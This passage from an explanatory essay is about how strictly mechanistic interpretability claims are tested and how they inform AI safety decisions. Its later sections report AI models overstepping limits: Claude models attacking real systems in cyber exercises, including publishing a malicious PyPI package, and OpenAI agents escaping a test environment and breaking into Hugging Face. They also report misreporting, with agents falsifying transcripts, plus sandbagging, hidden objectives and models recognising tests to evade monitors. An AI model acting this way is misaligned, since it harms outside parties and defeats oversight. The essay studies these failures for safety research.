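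Researchers can also respond to a bad score by making the circuit bigger. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences that initially mislead the reader, and reported circuits with faithfulness as low as 0.07 and as high as 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper took the low score as a sign that the circuit needed many more features. That explanation may be right, but a circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1, so researchers can explain any low score this way unless they limit the circuit's size beforehand.

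### Strict tests that circuits fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria for a good circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
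- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant connection matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The three tests were applied to six circuits. Two circuits in compiled transformers, where the right answer is known, passed all three. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for completing phrases with a later year, both in GPT-2 small, passed none.

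These tests can clearly refute some claims, but the equivalence test is arguably too strict. If a circuit's logit difference is 3.4 whenever the model's is 3.5, the circuit scores lower in every comparison and fails, although its faithfulness is 97%. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data do not reveal a departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the tests miss real departures.

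The two GPT-2 circuits did better on the team's easier tests. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But the team could remove about a fifth of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. With one kind of ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the indirect-object circuit, so damage alone is a poor guide to whether a circuit is right.

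All of these tests evaluate a list of connections. They don't establish whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, or whether a head does what its label suggests.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested explanations as well as circuits, using networks so small that they could try nearly every possibility. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

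They looked for circuits that give the right answer on their own and found 85. For each one, they listed the ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

Researchers can also work in the other direction, by proposing an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Here are two ways to compute XOR:

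1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The usual check is an interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons compute "A or B", as the first algorithm requires. She runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but replaces those neurons' values with the ones from a run on 1 and 1. With the same swap, the algorithm has "A or B" true and "A and B" false, so it gives 1, although both original runs give 0. If the network also gives 1, the proposal passes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

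Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to place one or the other of the two algorithms in this network with 100% accuracy, including some for each. The algorithms differ in their intermediate steps, so the test did not establish which of them, if either, the network uses.

The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This suggests that the problem arises partly because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so many explanations can fit it. A language model has to do far more with its parts, which may rule out many of the alternatives.

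The team concedes that toy networks may be misleading, but asks anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The thousands of explanations match only on the tests that they have all passed, which may not be enough even for a pragmatist who would accept many explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, someone who plans to edit the network needs to know which neurons compute "A or B", and that differs across the 159 placements.

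### When the mapping does the work

In a language model, a variable such as "the name that comes second" may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers look for a mapping from the model's internal values to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the dispute over editing facts, uses a linear mapping.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions:

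- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to every answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table if every input produces a different internal state. For each swap, the mapping can pick out whatever internal state makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from the mapping and is not evidence of how the network works.

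Such mappings can be learned. Sutter and colleagues used indirect-object sentences and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, models of every size with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences, although they couldn't do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

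In practice, flexible mappings don't fit everything. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because even the flexible one was too small. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but doesn't show that anyone can learn it from limited data.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions gives the test a real chance of failing, so a pass is informative. But linearity then becomes an auxiliary hypothesis, and if a network stores some variable non-linearly, the test will reject a true account. Loosening the restriction after a failure doesn't solve this problem, because with enough flexibility every account passes. Researchers need a separate reason to expect a particular kind of mapping, as the rules of Othello gave a reason to expect a network to represent discs as "mine" and "theirs".

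### Choosing the worse circuit

Even a test that accepts too many accounts would be useful if it ranked them correctly. Geng and colleagues checked this in October 2026. They ran four automated search methods on four language-model tasks, compared pairs of circuits of equal size, and scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then used new prompts to see how often each circuit gave the full model's answer. (For the task about years, they counted answers that made sense.)

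Under resample ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. In those pairs, choosing by the score lowered agreement by an average of one or two percentage points. With zero ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one search method the average loss was almost 12 points. Switching to a different score did not reliably fix the problem, since three different scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

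Geng and colleagues attribute this to the ablation, which changes the signals that reach the circuit from the rest of the model. A circuit can score well because it still works with the replacement signals. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. For 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so this figure would be more informative if we knew how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

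Under resample ablation, the score is a fair guide with a modest error rate, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Geng and colleagues also measured agreement with the model by ablating everything outside the circuit, so the "better" circuit is better by another ablation-based test rather than by direct comparison with the mechanism.

The standard tests can refute an account, but not reliably. Researchers can often blame a failed test on the ablation, and a passed test still leaves many incompatible accounts possible.

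### Making the tests harder to pass

One proposal is to fix the thresholds before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* did this in May 2026 for a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. It set four thresholds. The account and the network had to give nearly the same probabilities and have nearly the same weights, and the account had to predict the effects of patching and of ablation with a correlation above 0.99.

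The network missed the first threshold, with a discrepancy 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three, but the paper acknowledges that it could hardly have failed them. The account came directly from the network's weights, so it had to match them. A fixed threshold gives little protection if the researcher can still change how she calculates the number. The planned method for predicting patching effects had given correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks, and the paper replaced it with one that equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding.

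The thresholds were more useful when the paper applied the account to other networks of the same design. Correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure. This led to the hypothesis that separately trained networks do the same computation in rotated coordinates. After one network's internal values were rotated, a sparse autoencoder trained on another network could reconstruct them almost as well as the values it was trained on. However, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and missing one by a factor of 1.74 may not matter for most purposes.

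Held-out predictions take less work to test, because running a network on new prompts is quick. Choosing prompts that are new in a relevant way is harder. New names in the same 15 templates can expose overfitting, but they couldn't have revealed that GPT-2 small still finds the right name when both names repeat. It is better to set aside a whole kind of input and write down what the account implies for it. A researcher who revises her account after seeing the results needs a new reserved set.

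Testing rival accounts side by side takes more work, because somebody has to develop the rival until it makes definite predictions. Researchers can then run an experiment whose result one of the accounts gets wrong. Setting the name movers' signal to half strength was such an experiment, because the dormant-backup and constant-opposition accounts predict different responses.

In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues give two reasons why rival explanations can fit the same behaviour. There may be too little data to tell them apart, in which case it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. Or the network may really have several routes that can each produce the behaviour, and researchers then need more targeted interventions.

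Random baselines are the easiest remedy. For the dead-salmon paper, the team set the weights of BERT, an older language model, at random and gave it 300 film-review sentences. They found internal values that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of correlations tested should remove that result. But a probe also did better than chance, and only a comparison with a trained network can show how much that matters. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers to test where a mechanism is, or use a half-trained copy to test when it formed. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar.

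### Agents that test hypotheses

AI agents could make the more demanding remedies practical. Khan and colleagues built one that explains a circuit one component at a time. It makes observations, proposes a role for the component, and then plans an experiment, stating which result would support the proposal and which would refute it. If the experiment refutes the proposal, the agent tries another. Stating these criteria first is like fixing a threshold in advance, on a small scale, although the same agent also judges the result.

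The team used 84 small transformers whose mechanisms they knew from how the networks were made. They ran the agent with four language models and reported the best score on each measure. The agent chose the right label out of five for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Its free-text descriptions of components were weaker, with a best average of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but more often went wrong when testing them, with incomplete plans, code that crashed or questions left unresolved.

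Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because of a warning in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), published that March. Haklay's team had built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1, and its explanations compared quite well with published ones for six tasks. But when they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, which they used to grade the explanations, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

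Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could infer the answer despite the noise or because it had already memorized it. An agent's agreement with a famous paper is therefore not an independent replication.

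The published answer can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent would have lost points on a benchmark that scores agreement with the published answer.

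One proposed check doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. In all five tasks tested, groupings made by human experts did better on this measure than random groupings. The check can show that heads belong together, but not what they do.

### Exploring first

Researchers who prefer looser standards can argue that applying Shi and colleagues' strict tests to the indirect-object circuit in 2022 might have prevented or delayed the work on copy suppression and self-repair that grew out of the circuit's failures. Committing to a measure in advance also assumes that researchers know what to measure, and Google DeepMind's choice of reconstruction error shows that they may not.

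This is a good reason to publish accounts that haven't passed strict tests, but not to present them as established. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern a neural network itself and not the software around it, refer to real parts of the network, trace causes step by step, and are falsifiable. By this definition, an account that no result could count against falls outside the field.

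The definition doesn't say how to carry out the test, and their argument that a network can only be interpreted to some level of precision makes this harder. They say that the level and the measure of precision both depend on what the explanation is for. This is reasonable, since a rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee its behaviour. But a researcher who hasn't stated the required precision beforehand can lower it after a failed prediction and report that the account still holds.

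Researchers can explore freely and still make falsifiable claims if they use separate data for each. Someone studying a new circuit can try any ablation on one set of prompts and revise the circuit as often as she wants. Before she looks at a second set, she should record which ablation she will run, what she will measure, how precise she claims the account is, and what result would make her abandon it.

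## Using mechanistic accounts in safety decisions

How much testing a mechanistic account needs depends on what people plan to do with it. Suppose researchers think they have found the part of a language model that becomes active when the model detects a safety test. They could use it to decide which test results to investigate, to monitor the model, or to assure others that the model also behaves well outside tests. A mistake would be much more serious in the last case than in the first.

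| Use | Cost if the account is wrong | Testing it needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting what to investigate | Someone wastes a few days | Little, if other evidence will decide the question |
| Monitoring a model in use | Missed incidents and false alarms | Measured rates of both errors, on data like the data the monitor will see |
| Assuring that a dangerous mechanism is absent | A developer releases a dangerous model | Evidence that the method finds such mechanisms when they exist, including well-hidden ones |

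Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi followed a poor lead about the "cryptographic keys" direction, but a single experiment corrected their mistake. Strict testing beforehand would therefore have saved them no work.

A monitor can work even if nobody knows why. The ordinary probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly without any account of how Gemma recognises a harmful request. Its users still need to know its error rates and how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a quick second check, but not if it closes someone's account. A mechanistic account can help users predict when the error rates will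 change. For example, if the probe relies on brackets, it will fail when the formatting changes.

Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because one exception can matter more than thousands of successes. A circuit that reproduces nearly all of a model's right answers but few of its errors is little help to someone worried about the errors.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose an account correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 300 prompts in a row. If the account's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

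(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If the failure rate were above 1%, a researcher who ran 300 tests would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If she sees none, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. She would need 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 3 million to lower it to one in a million. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

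The tests may not be independent. If her 300 sentences come from 15 templates, and the account either works or fails on a whole template, she has effectively run only 15 tests, and the limit is about 18%.

The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones she tested. For example, testing GPT-2 small on standard indirect-object sentences, however many, would not have shown how much worse it does when the correct name is repeated.

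This problem especially affects safety tests, because models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recognise them. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, even 3 million passed tests would be little evidence of what it will do for real users.

### A test set for alignment

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would provide an independent check on models. He compared it to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training to find out what a model has learned. Training can teach a model to look safe, but it is less likely to teach an unsafe model to pass a check of its internals that was not used in training. Amodei therefore warned against training models directly on the output of interpretability tools. He also wanted tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems.

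Neel Nanda was less hopeful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and it is very hard to show that something is absent from the unexplained part. Nanda didn't think behavioural tests were on track to become highly reliable either, and wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

The comparison with a test set is also imperfect because researchers know the right answer for every item in a test set, but they don't know whether a newly trained model has a hidden objective. To measure how often their tools miss hidden objectives, they have to deliberately plant some in models.

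### Looking for a planted objective

In a blind auditing exercise, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other groups try to identify it. This is the field's closest equivalent to a severe test in Mayo's sense, because the auditors can easily fail and everyone will know if they do.

The hidden-goal test in which sparse autoencoders helped was an exercise of this kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, then gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, without access to its weights or training data. The successful teams also used behavioural tests and searched the training data, so their success is evidence for the whole set of tools, not specifically for the tools that examine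 the model's internals.

All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise doesn't measure how often auditors would miss a different objective or report a problem in a model that has none. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones did.

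A planted objective may also be harder to find than one that arises by accident. Anthropic got some evidence about the accidental kind in 2026, when its models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend).

### What did the models believe?

The attacks happened during exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

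Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In July it attributed the attacks to the models apparently mistaking the real internet for part of the simulation. The models had repeatedly said this in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

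The July explanation made a prediction that researchers could test in the same way, although it wasn't about circuits. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. When evidence of a real system was added just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%.

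Part of the explanation held up. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. The revised account attributes the incident to biased reading of the evidence and a reckless drive to finish the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence one piece at a time, they labelled 79% of it as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions.

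Anthropic also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last input, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This result is a useful addition to the account because moving the reminder could have had no effect.

Claude Opus 4.7 was different because it wrote openly that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. If this account is right, more evidence that the company was real should not change the model's behaviour, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised should.

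| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the target |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The researchers had expected the result in the second row before they ran the test. Someone who knew only that the model "was confused about its environment" would probably have expected a drop.

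A third model, an internal research model, attacked outside systems but stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence that the model would not knowingly attack a real company.

### What the internal evidence added

These experiments changed a model's input and recorded its behavior without examining its internals. Anthropic also used two tools that examine internal values. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing these values. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely they resemble the values that typically come before a given word.

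| Tool and signal | Where Anthropic looked | How often it appeared | Comparison given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-lens: words of doubt, such as "perhaps" | Sentences in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Autoencoder: "this is real" | 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation | 44 (19%) | None |
| Autoencoder: rationalisation | 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless | 103 (4%) | None |
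| Autoencoder: rationalisation | 210 answers in which the research model said it would stop for a real target, then carried on | 10 (5%) | No reliable signal when it acknowledged a real target and stopped |

The first row has a proper control, but the difference is small. The 19% in the second row is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder writes "real" when a model is working in a convincing simulation. The output of these autoencoders can also include made-up details. Anthropic points out that the third row has a harmless reading, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text.

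The control in the last row may be too small to help. In 225 answers, the research model wrote that it would stop, but it carried on in 210 of them, leaving 15 in which it stopped. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signal in them even if rationalisation were as common there as in the 210. Finding no signal in any of the 15 would rule out only rates above 18% at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three.

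Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That is a reasonable use of an uncertain tool, and it belongs in the first row of the table of uses. Anthropic also says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the written reasoning had just misled Anthropic about Mythos 5, and it corrected the mistake mainly through the reruns.

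The same reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought. They would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads internal values would not have to rely on the model's stated reasoning, but it might not have caught this incident either, since the internal signals in the table were present in only a minority of places.

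Even a perfect interpretability tool is useless to investigators who can't access the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts, and found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

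Anthropic examined Mythos 5 again in October, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported harmful behaviour in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

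### From system cards to a claim of low risk

Developers also use evidence from a model's internals before release, and report it in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and test results. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, for example, reports the experiment that suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The experiment gave a rough idea of how much the good results depended on that recognition, and so how far to trust them, without requiring a full account of how the recognition works.

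A claim about the overall risk from a model has to combine many such results. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

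Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have spread through a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. It has four supports:

- experience with earlier models;
- experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour;
- the particular training that the current models received;
- the alignment assessment.

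Evidence from inside the models fits best under the last of these, so the claim doesn't depend on any one mechanistic account being right. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find. Either problem would make behavioural tests less reliable, and reliable internal evidence would be most useful in those cases.

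METR reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

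That last criticism is about severity, since a low estimate is poor evidence of low risk if the same methods would probably have produced one even if the risk were high. The criticism also suggests that internal evidence contributed little to METR's agreement. A reader could discard every mechanistic account of these models and still accept that they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument from limited capability will get weaker as models improve, and developers will then need better evidence about what their models are disposed to do.

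### Anthropic's new priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. For years it had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at several levels of detail.

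The reasons Lindsey puts first for the change concern demand for the work rather than failed predictions. Safety teams need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape later models. Incidents like those of 2026 also require investigators who can work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had partly blamed disappointing results for its own change a year earlier.

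Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of evidence for safety decisions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend and warns that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

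Developers will probably rely more on internal evidence whether or not it has become more reliable. The team's new emphasis on monitoring and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour is encouraging because both allow frequent checks. Researchers can measure a monitor's error rates, and they can test a proposed cause by making a change to the prompt or the training that should remove the behaviour.

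### Three standards for a claim

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to be used as a form of evaluation, and they set three standards for its claims. Claims should be falsifiable, so that developers can use them to fix known faults; reproducible, so that developers can detect faulty reasoning behind plausible answers; and predictive, so that developers can find failures nobody has seen yet.

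The paper illustrates the problem with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it stands for "male", the model may just be detecting that the person is a man. Both interpretations can be falsifiable and reproducible on this data. Researchers can decide between them only by using sentences where the person is a doctor or a man but not both, such as one about a man with another job.

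Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These judgements cover whole families of accounts, and a particular account may do better or worse. The low mark for sparse autoencoders fits the finding that training with a different random seed produces many different features.

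The three standards matter most for assurance, where people rely on the account itself in situations nobody has tested. Applying all three to every use would be too strict. An investigator can follow a lead that has never predicted anything, and an operator can run a probe with good measured error rates before anyone can explain why it works.

### What to ask about past failures

Someone deciding whether to release a model will usually see only the latest version of a mechanistic account, after researchers have fixed the errors they know about. They should also ask for the earlier versions, the predictions researchers made from each one, when those predictions were written down, and which predictions failed.

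Only tests run after an account's last revision count as independent tests of it. Suppose an account has passed 300 tests, but only 20 of them came after its proposers revised it in response to a failure. Those 20 passes limit its failure rate to about 14% at 95% confidence, whereas 300 independent passes would limit it to about 1%.

Anyone relying on a mechanistic account for a safety decision should ask what it no longer covers. If its proposers responded to a wrong prediction by excluding long conversations, the remaining claim may be sound, but the decision-maker needs to know how often users have long conversations. If they blamed the measurement tool, the decision-maker should ask who checked the tool and how.

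The most useful record for a method meant to find hidden objectives is how many deliberately planted objectives it missed and how many models without hidden objectives it wrongly flagged. Different people should plant the objectives and run the method, and some of those planting them should try to defeat it. If a method has no recorded misses, anyone using it to make a safety decision should find out how many tests were run before being reassured.

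Outside access matters because a developer can leave failures out of its own report. METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and to let employees share confidential information. With that access, an evaluator can look for failed predictions that the developer didn't mention.
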